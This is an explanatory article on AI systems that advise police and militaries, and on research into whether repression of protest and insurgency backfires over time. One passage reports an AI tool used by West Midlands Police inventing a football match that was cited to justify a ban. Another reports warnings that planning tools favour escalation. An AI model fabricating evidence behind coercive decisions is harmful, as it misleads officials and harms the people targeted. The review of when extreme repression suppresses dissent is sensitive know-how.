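# Whether AI security advisers learn that repression can backfire

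## Security advisers and the question of delayed backlash

Police forces, interior ministries and armies increasingly use AI to forecast disorder, rank people and places by risk, and suggest responses. A *security adviser* is an AI system whose forecasts, scores or recommendations inform decisions on policing, public order or counterinsurgency. Repression often quiets a place at first but sometimes produces more dissent later, a long-standing problem in the study of political conflict. A security adviser that learns mainly from early results may therefore recommend repression too readily.

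A police commander who expects a large anti-government protest in the city on Saturday can order mass arrests beforehand, ban the march, keep a light police presence at its edges, or negotiate a route and an end time with the organisers. An adviser that compares these options by their results on Sunday morning may rank mass arrests first, since nobody marched or broke a window. Six months later, the ranking could be quite different. Friends and relatives of the people in custody may have joined the movement, and organisers who were willing to negotiate may have lost their followers to others who were not. Alternatively, the arrests may have ended the movement. Studies of real campaigns have found both results.

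### What counts as backfire

*Repression* is a state's coercion of people who oppose it or might oppose it, ranging from bans and arrests to killing. The mass arrests and the ban count as repression, but negotiation does not. A light police presence counts only if the officers begin to coerce people. *Dissent* is collective action against a government, peaceful or violent, including protests, strikes and rebel attacks. Because dissent includes peaceful marches, a fall in dissent does not prove that the city has become safer.

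*Backfire*, or *backlash*, means more dissent than there would have been without the repression. The comparison is with a course of events that nobody observes, because the police cannot both arrest the organisers and leave them free. Write Y(arrest) for the number of protests in a given month if the police make mass arrests, and Y(talk) for the number in the same month if they negotiate. The effect of choosing arrests over talks is

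Y(arrest) − Y(talk)

and the arrests have backfired in that month if the difference is above zero.

Before-and-after counts of protests can mislead in either direction. Suppose the city had ten protests in the month before the arrests and five in the month after. If protesters were already losing interest and would have held only two protests under negotiation, the arrests led to three more protests than negotiation would have. Now suppose that protests rose from ten to twenty when they would otherwise have risen to forty. In that case, repression reduced dissent even though the number of protests doubled.

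The difference can also change sign over time. For example, arrests might prevent eight protests in the first month, then cause three extra protests in each of the next six. Anyone who stops counting after the first month will conclude that the arrests worked, even though they lead to a net increase of ten protests over the seven months.

### Four kinds of adviser

The systems now in use or under development differ in their inputs, their outputs and who acts on those outputs. The newest kind relies on language models, programs that learn to generate text from very large amounts of existing text.

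| Kind of adviser | Input | Output | Typical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place-based crime forecast | Dates and locations of past crimes, sometimes features of the area | Expected crime by area over the coming days or weeks | Police who plan patrols |
| Score or flag for an individual | Criminal records, vehicle movements, other personal data | A risk score or an alert about one person | Officers who decide whom to watch or stop |
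| Unrest forecast | News, social media, records of earlier conflict, economic data | The probability or scale of protest or violence in a region | Analysts, diplomats, interior ministries |
| Planning tool built on a language model | Reports, messages and images, plus the user's question | Written options, often in ranked order | Commanders and their staff |

West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, has used a place-based forecast since April 2024, which the College of Policing describes in *Knife crime prediction model* (2024). The force's data laboratory uses records of past knife crime, and of crime in general, to forecast the number and likely locations of knife offences by people under 25 over a four-week period. The forecasts appear on a dashboard that only the force's youth violence team can open. The team considers them alongside intelligence reports, then writes patrol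 plans for local units. The force says the model is, on average, 38% more accurate than a traditional hot-spot approach. The College still classes the practice as "untested", and the accuracy figure, which concerns where knife crime happens, doesn't show whether the patrols reduced it.

The British government plans to have a working national crime map, covering England and Wales, by 2030, according to its August 2025 press release *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, and to detect early signs of anti-social behaviour as well as knife crime. In April 2026 the project was entering its development phase, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026).

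Some police already use AI to score individuals. *England and Wales*, a news report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, draws on an academic survey, Probable Futures, which counted at least 27 AI tools in active use by police, prosecution, prison and probation bodies in England and Wales. One tool, at West Yorkshire Police, scores each offender's likelihood of reoffending. Another estimates the chance that an investigation into a minor assault or a public order offence will succeed.

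The US Border Patrol applies similar methods to drivers. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes how cameras read licence plates and an algorithm flags vehicles by origin, destination and route. Agents inspect the flags and may tip off local police, who find a traffic offence to justify a stop. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, acting on a Border Patrol request, stopped a delivery driver named Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Officers found no contraband but arrested Gutierrez Lugo over several thousand dollars in cash that the driver's supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors never brought charges.

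*A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) names the units behind some of these stops as Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. It identifies one in the Spokane sector in Washington State and one in the Laredo sector in Texas. In a Homeland Security document from a Montana case, an agent on the Spokane team described reviewing people's financial activity and passing intelligence to local police. This describes a person searching databases, and the word "predictive" in the team's name does not establish that an algorithm scored the driver.

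Unrest forecasts are the closest of the four to the subject of repression, but there is little public record of police using them. The best-documented systems come from research. In the 2010s, with funding from the American intelligence community, a team led from Virginia Tech ran EMBERS, which used news, social media and other open sources to issue alerts about coming protests in Latin America. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, still publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It covers war rather than street protest, and it supports early warning by governments and aid agencies, not everyday policing.

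The military is ahead of the police in planning tools. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American forces, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets and give commanders ranked courses of action. They write that Anthropic's language model Claude is reportedly part of one such system, Palantir's Maven Smart System.

British police have no announced equivalent, including at PoliceAI, the national centre that the government launched in June 2026. According to the launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the centre will receive £75 million over three years, and pilots are planned in up to ten forces to help officers triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence. A government factsheet from the same week, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists the rest of the first year's work: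 case file assistants, analysis of CCTV, transcription, translation, and a "full exploration" of Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant. Forecasting unrest is not on the list. Operational decisions on what the models produce remain with the chief officer of each force, not PoliceAI.

Still, a general-purpose assistant used by police can become a planning tool as soon as someone asks it about Saturday's march. The law firm CMS (2026) describes a similar case, in which West Midlands Police used AI to help justify barring Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match against Aston Villa. The AI produced a reference to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, and the force at first denied having used AI. The ban was a public order measure against football supporters rather than repression of dissidents, but AI-generated text could lead to a coercive decision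 about a political march in the same way.

Most of these deployments concern knife crime, smuggling or war, but the same techniques can predict disorder with little change. For example, a model that ranks streets by expected stabbings can rank them by expected disorder if it is trained on records of disorder instead.

### How the systems learn, and where choice enters

Developers typically train crime forecasting and risk scoring models to predict labels. They collect past cases, such as each neighbourhood in each month, and record the facts known at the time along with a label for what followed, such as whether there was a stabbing. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model estimates what will happen if the police carry on roughly as they did in the data, but not how the results of mass arrests would differ from those of talks.

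In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, in a simulator or in the world, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The system's choices therefore depend heavily on what the reward measures and how much the designers discount rewards that arrive late. None of the police tools above is publicly known to learn this way from decisions on the street.

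Language models first learn by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. That text includes histories of massacres that drew more people into a revolt and official accounts of crackdowns that restored order. Developers then train the models further, partly by trial and reward, on answers that people or other models have rated.

Most deployed tools only make predictions, but they may still favour repression, because somebody has to turn those predictions into decisions and that step involves optimization.

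A force can leave out delayed backlash when it sets the threshold above which a score triggers a response. Suppose that a needless intervention does 1 unit of harm, a missed incident does 9, and an intervention always prevents the incident. If p is the probability of an incident, the average harm is 9p from waiting and 1 − p from intervening, so intervening does less harm whenever p is above 0.1. Now add 3 units of delayed harm from the anger that every intervention causes, whether or not the forecast was right. The average harm from intervening becomes 1 − p + 3, and the threshold rises to 0.4, although the forecast has not changed. A force that leaves out the delayed harm will also intervene when p is between 0.1 and 0.4, and its own calculations will justify doing so. The College of Policing reports that West Midlands Police does count the cost of false alarms, in terms of patrol resources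 and value for money.

Ranking also shapes decisions, most of all in planning tools. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in their memo that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A commander given a ranked list of three ways to carry out arrests may never consider negotiation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that these tools may favour escalation because they optimise for tactical results and give too little weight to political consequences, which is close to the worry about delayed backlash. They base their list of technical failures on experiments with language models, and present harm in the field as a plausible extension.

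People can act on the same forecast in very different ways. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson describes a model that might pick out late-night petrol stations as risky because people gather there and get into fights. The programme around that model proposed changes to the physical surroundings, whereas Border Patrol flags lead to roadside stops and searches. Insiders disagree about how well those flags work. One former agent told Tau and Burke that 85% of the stops in one programme turned up contraband, while a former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. Both judged the flags by what searches found, which would not count a driver who found the search humiliating and stopped cooperating with the police.

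### Three questions about an adviser

The question of whether an AI security adviser has learned that repression can backfire has three parts, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

1. **Does the system know that repression can backfire?** A language model can be asked to explain the idea and give historical cases. A knife crime forecast has nowhere to hold such a proposition, though its numbers might still reflect the pattern if the records do.
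2. **Can it estimate when?** This means telling the circumstances in which repression backfires from those in which it suppresses dissent, and putting a rough date on the effect. A system that predicts backlash after every arrest fails here just as a system that never predicts it does.
3. **Does its advice reflect it?** A language model might give an excellent account of backlash when asked about history, then recommend mass arrests when a commander asks how to keep Saturday quiet. The reverse is possible too. A model may advise against arrests because its developers trained it to avoid endorsing force, with no estimate of the consequences behind the advice.

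## How dissent responds to repression over time

An adviser can learn that repression backfires only if its trainers wait long enough to record the result. The wait needed varies widely between places. In Bangladesh, protests rose within a day of killings. In Zimbabwe, repression made people more willing to protest, but researchers could no longer detect the change a few weeks later. In western Ukraine, the effect of deportations in the 1940s still showed in election results about sixty years later.

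### Iran in 1978

*Concessions, Repression, and Political Protest in the Iranian Revolution*, by the political scientist Karen Rasler (1996), is the best-known account of repression's effect on protest reversing over time. It analyses protest, repression and government concessions from late 1977 to early 1979. Repression reduced protest in the short term and increased it in the long term. The revolution took little more than a year, so "long term" here means weeks or at most a few months.

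Rasler traced the later increase to spatial diffusion, the spread of protest to new places. On 9 January 1978, security forces shot at demonstrators in the holy city of Qom, killing several. Shia Muslims traditionally gather to mourn on the fortieth day after a death, so on 18 February people in many cities held memorials for those killed in Qom. The memorial in Tabriz turned into a riot, and troops killed more people. At the end of March, forty days after Tabriz, mourners marched in Yazd and elsewhere, and the police again opened fire. A shooting could frighten people in the city where it happened and still give people in other cities a reason and a date to assemble.

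Suppose a country's only protests are in one city, which has ten a week, and a police shooting cuts them to four. Six weeks later the city still has four, but mourners now hold three a week in each of five towns that had been quiet. This brings the national total to 19, almost double what it was before the shooting. An adviser scored only on the city where the police fired would count the shooting as a success however long it waited.

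The pattern recurred on a larger scale that autumn. On 8 September security forces killed many demonstrators in Tehran. Shadmehr and Boleslavsky recount that larger protests soon followed and strikes spread across the country.

Repression alone can't explain why protest spread nationally after the January 1978 shooting. The Shah's forces had also put down a protest by seminary students in Qom in June 1975, and no national wave followed. One explanation is that the Islamist opposition had become more optimistic about its chances in the weeks before January 1978. If so, the same shooting would have had a different long-term effect three years earlier.

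### Days and weeks

Bangladesh is the clearest recent case of rapid backfire. In early July 2024, students were protesting against a quota system for government jobs, mostly on campuses in the capital, Dhaka. On 16 July six protesters died. One was Abu Sayeed, an unarmed 23-year-old student, and a video of the police shooting him went viral almost immediately. Protests spread to all eight of the country's administrative divisions, and on 5 August the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, resigned and fled.

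Siddiqui and Roy (2025), in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution*, compared daily counts of protests and deaths across the eight divisions. Their main model controls for lasting differences between divisions and for anything that affected the whole country on a given day, such as an internet shutdown. It therefore tests whether a division that had more deaths than usual one day, relative to the others, had more protests the next. They found no clear relationship before 16 July. From 16 July onwards, more deaths were followed by more protests the next day. They used the square roots of both counts so that a few extreme days would not dominate the results. On their estimates, if a division would otherwise have had nine protests in a day, four deaths the day before would raise that to about twelve.

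A separate model of national totals gives a similar result. Protests rose the day after an unexpected jump in deaths, then perhaps dipped around the third day. The model uses ten days of lags on only about two months of data, so its estimates beyond the first day are rough.

The data show that killings and next-day protests rose together within the same divisions, over and above the national wave. They are weaker on several other points:

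- The death count covers all political violence, not only killings by the state.
- There was little lethal violence before 16 July for anyone to react to, so the lack of an effect in that period says little about how people would have reacted.
- The protest count treats a march of fifty people and a march of fifty thousand as one event each.
- Simpler models that pool all the observations disagree. One finds local backfire, while another finds none and links deaths elsewhere in the country to fewer protests.
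- The series ends on the day the government fell, so it cannot show any later effect.

Siddiqui and Roy also argue that the video mattered more than the number of deaths, because the shift in behaviour looks sharper when dated to 16 July (0.33) than to 19 July (0.22), when more people died. But each estimate has a standard error of about 0.12, so the difference could easily be chance. The video may well have mattered, but comparing the two dates doesn't test whether it did.

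They also trained a forecasting model of a kind a security adviser might use. On days not used in training, it explained about 65% of the variation in protest, and it drew over 91% of its predictive power from one input, recent "excessive force against protesters". So a very short-range forecast can detect the link between force and later protest when protesters respond quickly. However, this input records protests that the authorities met with force, so it tends to be high whenever there are many protests, whether or not the force caused any of them.

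In Chile, protesters' response to repression depended on the repressive tactic. Castro (2024), in *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion*, studied the protests that began in October 2019 after a rise in public transport fares. The data cover 3,318 protests and 2,305 acts of repression in 346 municipalities over 74 days. Castro estimated how well each tactic predicted the number of protests in the same municipality one, three and seven days later, allowing for earlier protests, the weather, police numbers and the day of the week. The table converts the estimates into the approximate change in expected protests for each additional recorded act of repression.

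| Tactic | Incidents | Previous day | Previous three days | Previous seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber bullets | 1,191 | No clear change | 4% fewer | 2.5% fewer |
| Beatings | 750 | No clear change | No clear change | 8% fewer |
| Arrests | 258 | No clear change | 8% more | No clear change |
| Tear gas and water cannon | 106 | No clear change | No clear change | 25% more |

The most violent tactics were associated with less protest, and tear gas and water cannon with more, but only over a week. Castro writes in the discussion that beatings and arrests immediately increased protest, but neither one-day estimate is distinguishable from zero when the control variables are included.

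The figures are correlations, and the police may have used more force where they already expected more protest. Castro's data on repression come from legal complaints of abuse compiled by Chile's human rights institute, so the recorded incidents probably happened, but any that nobody reported are missing. The 258 arrests all led to complaints, so they may differ a good deal from ordinary arrests.

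A study of the 2013 Gezi Park campaign in Turkey found the opposite for arrests. Demirel-Pegg and Rasler (2020) distinguished selective repression, meaning arrests of activists away from demonstrations, from indiscriminate violence against whoever was in the crowd. The targeted arrests reduced the rate of protest, and the violence increased it. The study counts mass arrests as indiscriminate unless the police are pursuing particular people. For the commander worried about Saturday's march, detaining a dozen known organisers beforehand resembles the tactic that reduced protest in Turkey, while arresting everyone in a neighbourhood resembles the one that increased it.

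LeBas and Young (2024), in *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty*, followed individuals rather than places. They surveyed the same mostly urban panel five times between July and November 2018, around Zimbabwe's July election. The campaign had been unusually open, but soon after the vote soldiers fired on an opposition protest in Harare, killing seven people, and a wave of arrests, beatings and abductions followed. Interviewers reached between 219 and 242 people in each round, calling on WhatsApp because the government can tap ordinary calls. They asked whether people in the respondent's community had suffered threats, assault or loss of property because of their politics, and how likely the respondent was to join a protest.

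LeBas and Young compared the change in answers among people who had just seen or heard of local repression with the change among people who had not. This removes lasting differences between individuals, such as a general interest in politics. Among opposition supporters and people with no party, exposure raised the stated likelihood of protesting by 0.54 points on a four-point scale. People who had seen neither repression nor dissent averaged 0.75, just below "a little bit likely", so this is a large rise. In the next round, two to four weeks after exposure, they could no longer detect an effect. Ruling party supporters did not change their answers.

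LeBas and Young measured only intentions. They deliberately did not ask whether anyone had protested, because leaked answers could have endangered respondents. With so few respondents, they could also have missed a small lasting effect. Even so, the timing is the reverse of Iran's. A researcher measuring opinion in Zimbabwe would have found backfire straight after the crackdown but would probably have missed it a month later. The government stayed in power and kept repressing the opposition.

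### Weeks and months

The best evidence on delays of several weeks between repression and dissent comes from war. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro, 2010) examines insurgent attacks after foreign or government forces killed civilians. Most such deaths are accidents rather than attempts to coerce opponents, so they are not strictly repression, but the attacks that follow show how people respond when the forces fighting an insurgency kill their neighbours.

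In Afghanistan, Condra and colleagues matched districts with similar past trends in violence, then compared those where international forces had killed civilians with those where they had not. A typical incident of civilian killing led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the following six weeks, with no immediate jump. If civilians had simply stopped informing on insurgents, attacks should have risen at once, so the researchers concluded from the delay that the deaths had made more people willing to fight out of a desire for revenge.

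They found no similar response in Iraq, and suggested that the limits on insurgent violence differ between conflicts. Two of them, Condra and Shapiro, later found in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) that killings of civilians by the American-led Coalition did predict more insurgent attacks in Iraq from 2004 to 2009, though not in areas of mixed population. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) found that Iraqis gave Coalition forces fewer tips after those forces killed civilians. The lack of a response in Iraq was therefore less general than it first appeared. Evidence from other wars is mixed, and Jason Lyall's study of Russian shelling in Chechnya found fewer insurgent attacks afterwards.

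Recent events in Iran show how hard it is to track dissent's response to repression over months. Security forces put down a wave of protest there in January 2026, and public demonstrations largely stopped. According to *From Streets to Gravesites*, a report by the Austrian research institute oiip, dissent then returned in other forms. Mourners gathered forty days after the deaths in the crackdown, as they had in 1978, and students were mobilising by late February. Then war broke out with the United States and Israel, which brought harsher repression and, for a time, rallied people behind the government. Nobody can say how the movement would have developed without the war.

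The Iranian government put down uprisings in 2017–18, 2019, 2022 and 2026. MERIP's *Rethinking Political Change in Iran from Protest to War* (2026) warns against treating such short-term defeats as proof that collective action has failed. An AI adviser that looked only one month ahead could have counted all four crackdowns as successes. But the sequence doesn't prove that repression backfired, since economic hardship could have caused the later uprisings however the police handled the earlier ones.

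### Decades

In the 1940s, Soviet security services deported more than 250,000 people from western Ukraine to Siberia to suppress a nationalist insurgency, which was eventually defeated. In *The Political Legacy of Violence*, Rozenas, Schutte and Zhukov (2017) compared communities that had lost different numbers of people, using two methods to separate the effect of the deportations from that of other local differences. Some sixty years later, communities that had lost more people were significantly less likely to vote for parties seen as pro-Russian.

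This is evidence of a lasting political effect, but it fits the definition of backfire only loosely, because the effect was on voting rather than protest and the Soviet state no longer existed by then. A Chilean case fits better, because voters were judging the same government that had repressed them. Bautista, González and colleagues found in *The Geography of Repression and Opposition to Autocracy* (2023) that places that suffered more repression after the 1973 military coup voted more heavily against Augusto Pinochet's rule in the 1988 plebiscite.

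*Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) offers an explanation for why backlash can take so long. It covers eight decades of local political behaviour in Ukraine after the famine of 1932–34, in which Stalin's policies starved more than three million people to death. The communities hit hardest by the famine behaved more loyally than others while Moscow could credibly threaten to punish opposition, and showed more opposition when that threat weakened. On this account, resentment persists throughout and people act on it once it is safe enough, so the delay between repression and backlash has no fixed length. A security adviser could therefore correctly predict twenty years of obedience and still be wrong to expect it to continue.

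*The Repression-Dissent Nexus in High-Threat Environments* (2025) uses the Romanian Gulag, the communist government's system of prisons and labour camps, to argue that living near repressive institutions fosters norms of opposition to the regime. These norms are important to the theory because they can outlast the anger of the people who first held them. Children can learn them from parents and neighbours without having seen a camp.

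### Why repression backfires, and how quickly

Anger should act fastest, within hours or days of people hearing the news. Demirel-Pegg and Rasler describe how violence that the public sees as unjust can lead bystanders to join the dissent when their anger outweighs their fear. The news must first reach a sympathetic audience, so a video or an internet shutdown can matter a great deal. LeBas and Young measured emotions directly in Zimbabwe. After local repression, opposition supporters and people with no party became less happy and angrier, although the increase in anger was only weakly significant. They also felt slightly warmer towards the opposition, by five points on a 100-point scale. Anger should fade unless something renews it, which is consistent with the short-lived effect in Zimbabwe. In Iran, mourning ceremonies could renew anger every forty days.

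People also learn from repression, and what they learn can make them more or less willing to protest. They learn from a crackdown that protest is dangerous, but they may also conclude that the government is more brutal or more frightened than they had thought. In Zimbabwe, people who had seen repression thought protest was riskier but were more willing to join one, so the lesson about danger cannot explain their response. Castro found signs of the lesson about brutality in a national survey of Chileans taken during the protests. People interviewed the day after police used tear gas or water cannon in their municipality were more likely to justify protest marches and to think that the police had violated human rights.

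In Zimbabwe, seeing other people protest had a longer effect than seeing repression did. It raised willingness to protest by 0.58 points, and the rise lasted into the next round of interviews several weeks later. It also came with a stronger expectation that others would protest. This suggests how a movement might outlast the anger that started it. A crackdown could anger a few thousand people enough to march the next day, and others who see them could conclude that many people share their views and join in. LeBas and Young measured the separate steps but did not follow anyone through all of them.

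Backlash can also mean that people stop giving the government information. The fall in tips that Shaver and Shapiro found in Iraq is a direct measure of this lost cooperation, which can begin as soon as people decide not to call. The government's opponents can then move more freely, and its own information gets worse. An adviser that relies on tips would have less information just as the danger grew.

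Recruiting people and building networks takes longer. Someone has to find angry people, decide to trust them, and perhaps train and arm them, so weeks or months seem a reasonable guess. The delay in Afghanistan fits this, but Condra and colleagues inferred recruitment from the timing of attacks rather than observing it. *The Rebel Alliance Strikes Back* uses more direct evidence from records of who took part in the activities of the Republic of New Africa, a black nationalist group in the United States. After repression, the group as a whole challenged the authorities more often. Members who had personally experienced repression took part more, while those who had not tended to withdraw.

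If detention makes the people detained more active but deters everyone else, the total effect depends on how many are detained. Suppose the police detain 20 of a group's 100 members and later release them. If each of the 20 then attends two more meetings a month and each of the other 80 attends one fewer, total attendance falls by 40. If the police detain 50 instead and members respond the same way, attendance rises by 50. Repression can also break networks faster than it builds them, particularly when it removes leaders whom nobody can replace. Demirel-Pegg and Rasler explain the effect of targeted arrests in Turkey this way.

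The slowest cause is one generation passing hostility or norms on to the next. The Ukrainian studies measured deportation, famine and later political behaviour, but not the conversations at home or local commemorations that may have connected them.

### Compared with what?

Negotiating with protesters, granting a demand or letting a march go ahead may also have delayed effects. The studies above mostly compare more repression with less, and none directly compares arrests with talks.

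Far less research exists on states' non-repressive responses to protest. *The forgotten protest dynamics* (2026) examines how such a response to one protest affects people's later protest behaviour, and through which psychological mechanisms. Researchers have often assumed, without checking, that a concession ends a protest because it removes the protesters' reason to continue. A concession might instead teach people that protesting works, and so, like repression, it could produce quiet at first and more protest later.

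Governments also tend to mix concessions with force, which makes the effect of either hard to isolate. Rasler found that in Iran the mixture could increase protest. Chile's government announced a package of social reforms within days of the first riots, while its police were still firing rubber bullets, and the protests went on for months. In Bangladesh, the Supreme Court sharply cut the job quotas on 21 July 2024, which met much of the students' original demand. But the police had killed Abu Sayeed five days earlier, and the movement went on to demand the prime minister's resignation. The same ruling on 10 July might have ended the protests. An adviser that learned from such cases could easily conclude that concessions fail, when they may fail only after security forces have killed many protesters.

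### The evidence by delay

The table lists the main findings from the shortest delay to the longest. "More" and "less" refer to dissent, or to the closest thing the researchers measured.

| Study | Place and measure | Delay | Direction of effect | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and Roy | Bangladesh, protests | One day | More after 16 July; no clear effect before | June to 5 August 2024 |
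| Castro | Chile, protests | One to seven days | Less after rubber bullets and beatings; more after arrests, tear gas and water cannon | 74 days |
| Demirel-Pegg and Rasler | Turkey, protests | Within the campaign | Less after targeted arrests; more after violence against crowds | The 2013 campaign, May to September |
| LeBas and Young | Zimbabwe, intention to protest | Days to weeks | More at first; no detectable effect two to four weeks later | July to November 2018 |
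| Rasler | Iran, protests | Weeks, at most a few months | Less at first, then more as protest spread | Late 1977 to early 1979 |
| Condra and colleagues | Afghanistan and Iraq, insurgent attacks | About six weeks | More in Afghanistan; no similar rise in Iraq | Weeks to months after each incident |
| Bautista and colleagues | Chile, vote against the dictatorship | Up to 15 years | More | 1973 to 1988 |
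| Rozenas and Zhukov | Ukraine, loyalty to Moscow | Years to decades | Less while punishment was likely; more once the threat eased | Eight decades |
| Rozenas, Schutte and Zhukov | Western Ukraine, votes for pro-Russian parties | About 60 years | More opposition | 1940s to the twenty-first century |
| *The Repression-Dissent Nexus in High-Threat Environments* | Romania, norms of opposition | Long term | More, according to its theory | Long term |

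## When repression suppresses dissent

Most of the studies so far found that dissent eventually increased after repression. The strongest evidence to the contrary comes from Chechnya, where rebel attacks fell in villages that Russian artillery had shelled. Other research suggests that very severe repression often reduces rebellion where moderate repression increases it, and that censorship makes repression more likely to succeed. An AI adviser that learned all of this correctly could have grounds to recommend harsher measures.

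### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 artillery strikes on Chechen towns and villages between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people. Chechnya seemed a likely place for repression to backfire, because observers often described the war as a spiral in which each side's brutality provoked the other's.

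Armies usually shell places where they expect to find rebels, so it is hard to separate the effect of the shelling from the reasons for it. In Chechnya the targets were closer to random. A base at Shali accounted for 71% of the shelling, and its doctrine called for barrages at random times without any sign of enemy movement. Lyall attributes most of the rest, from a base at Khankala, to accidents and drunken soldiers. Population, poverty and altitude were barely better than a coin toss at predicting which villages would be hit.

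To guard against any remaining pattern in the shelling, Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled. The villages in each pair were similar in size, poverty, terrain, the presence of a Russian garrison, and the number of rebel attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. For example, he paired Sharo-Argun, a mountain village of 540 people where a strike killed one resident in June 2005, with Guni, a village of 710.

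| Villages | Average attacks, 90 days before | Average attacks, 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The change in the second row estimates what would have happened without the shelling. Subtracting it leaves a fall of 0.51 attacks per village, or about 24%. Across all the strikes, this is about 81 fewer attacks (95% confidence interval 28 to 136). The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the shelling fairly clearly reduced attacks.

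Lyall suggests that residents may have blamed the rebels for drawing fire and pressed them to stop. Larger-scale violence can also cut rebels off from food, money and recruits. The study counted attacks but did not observe either process.

Ninety days is short compared with many of the delays other researchers have found. Lyall considered whether grievances work like a "slow fuse" and measured how long rebels took to launch their first attack after a strike. They were most likely to attack in the first two weeks, and the estimates show no further first attacks after day 75. These results make a delay of a few months unlikely. They are much weaker evidence about a delay of years, partly because the statistical model assumes that the chance of an attack either rises steadily or falls steadily, so it can't represent a village that stays quiet for two years and then rebels.

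Rebels might also have moved their attacks elsewhere. Lyall matched 420 neighbours of shelled villages with 420 neighbours of unshelled ones, all within five kilometres. Attacks fell from 1.55 to 1.43 near the shelled villages and from 1.72 to 1.62 near the others, and the difference between those declines could easily be due to chance. Most rebel groups organised by village, which makes displacement over longer distances less likely too. But if news of a shelling angered people across Chechnya and led to more attacks everywhere, comparing shelled with unshelled villages would miss the effect, because attacks would rise equally in both.

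The Russian army never seriously tried to win people over, so Lyall could not test whether doing so would have reduced attacks more. Lyall also warns against using ninety-day results to judge who will win a war, and describes random violence against civilians as morally abhorrent and a war crime.

One of Lyall's historical examples shows how suppression can look like backfire in the records. After German soldiers razed the Russian village of Liakhovo during the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. The historian Alexander Hill found that existing bands had split up because large groups had become too dangerous. According to Hill, German repression kept partisan violence down until autumn 1943, when the war was clearly turning against Germany. By 1944, about 24,000 local people had joined the partisans. An adviser that counted bands would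 have reported backfire too early, and one that stopped counting attacks in the summer of 1943 would have missed the later surge.

### The threshold hypothesis

Zhukov (2022), who also worked on the Ukrainian studies of deportation and famine, tries to reconcile the two bodies of evidence in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*. Zhukov argues that repression increases rebellion at low and moderate levels and reduces it at extreme ones. In this theory, civilians in a war zone mainly want to survive, and they cooperate with whichever side makes that more likely. Moderate government violence creates new enemies and leaves the rebels able to recruit them. Above a threshold, the rebels lose people faster than they can replace them.

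Zhukov tests this with a *dose-response curve*, which shows the average response expected at each dose. Here the dose is the number of violent government acts in a district in one month, from arrests to air strikes, and the response is the number of rebel attacks there in the next month. The Chechen data cover 14 districts from 2000 to 2012, with 35,130 government acts and 9,451 rebel ones. Leaving out the control variables, the first model is

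ln(attacks next month) = b₁T + b₂T²

where T is the dose. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the curve rises and then falls. In Chechnya the model predicts less than one rebel attack after a month with no government violence, 18 after a month with 100 government acts, and less than one again after 250.

A curve fitted with a squared term has to turn somewhere, so it could show a fall where rebel attacks merely level off. Zhukov therefore fitted a second model that allows a sudden break at whatever dose fits the data best. It also shows a drop, at 187 government acts a month. But just before the drop it predicts 297 rebel attacks a month, and no district in the data had more than 64. The average district had 17 government acts a month, so both models have very few observations at the doses where repression is supposed to start working.

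Extreme months may also differ from ordinary ones in ways that nobody recorded. The army might have launched its biggest operations when it had already cornered the rebels, in which case attacks would have fallen anyway. Zhukov weighted the data to weaken the link between government violence and other measured conditions, but weighting cannot adjust for unmeasured ones.

The wider test covers 71 countries and uses four conflict datasets. Each range in the table spans the results of the two models.

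| Records | Countries analysed | Curve rises, then falls | Curve only rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Conflict Location and Event Data | 52 | 94–96% | 2–4% |
| Uppsala Georeferenced Event Dataset | 33 | 85–94% | 6–12% |
| Worldwide Atrocities Dataset | 24 | 60–65% | 5% |
| Social Conflict Analysis Database | 35 | 71–80% | 3–9% |

The pattern is common in these countries, but they are not typical, because Zhukov had to leave out those where the level of repression varied too little to fit a curve. The adjustments for other causes are also less thorough than those for Chechnya. For governments with many secret police agencies, the typical threshold is 5.7 standard deviations above the average level of repression in one model and 1.3 in the other. The general shape of the curve is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much violence would be "enough" in a particular country.

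The two studies of Chechnya seem to conflict. Lyall found that attacks fell after strikes that killed fewer than two people on average, while Zhukov found that modest levels of government violence led to more attacks. Perhaps attacks fell in shelled villages while people elsewhere in the district retaliated, although Lyall found no sign of this in neighbouring villages. Or soldiers and rebels may simply have been active in the same districts at the same times, which would make Zhukov's curve rise without any backfire. Lyall's study is less prone to this error because the strikes were nearly random. If this overlap in activity explains the difference, the rising half of Zhukov's curve exaggerates backfire, just as the falling half may exaggerate suppression.

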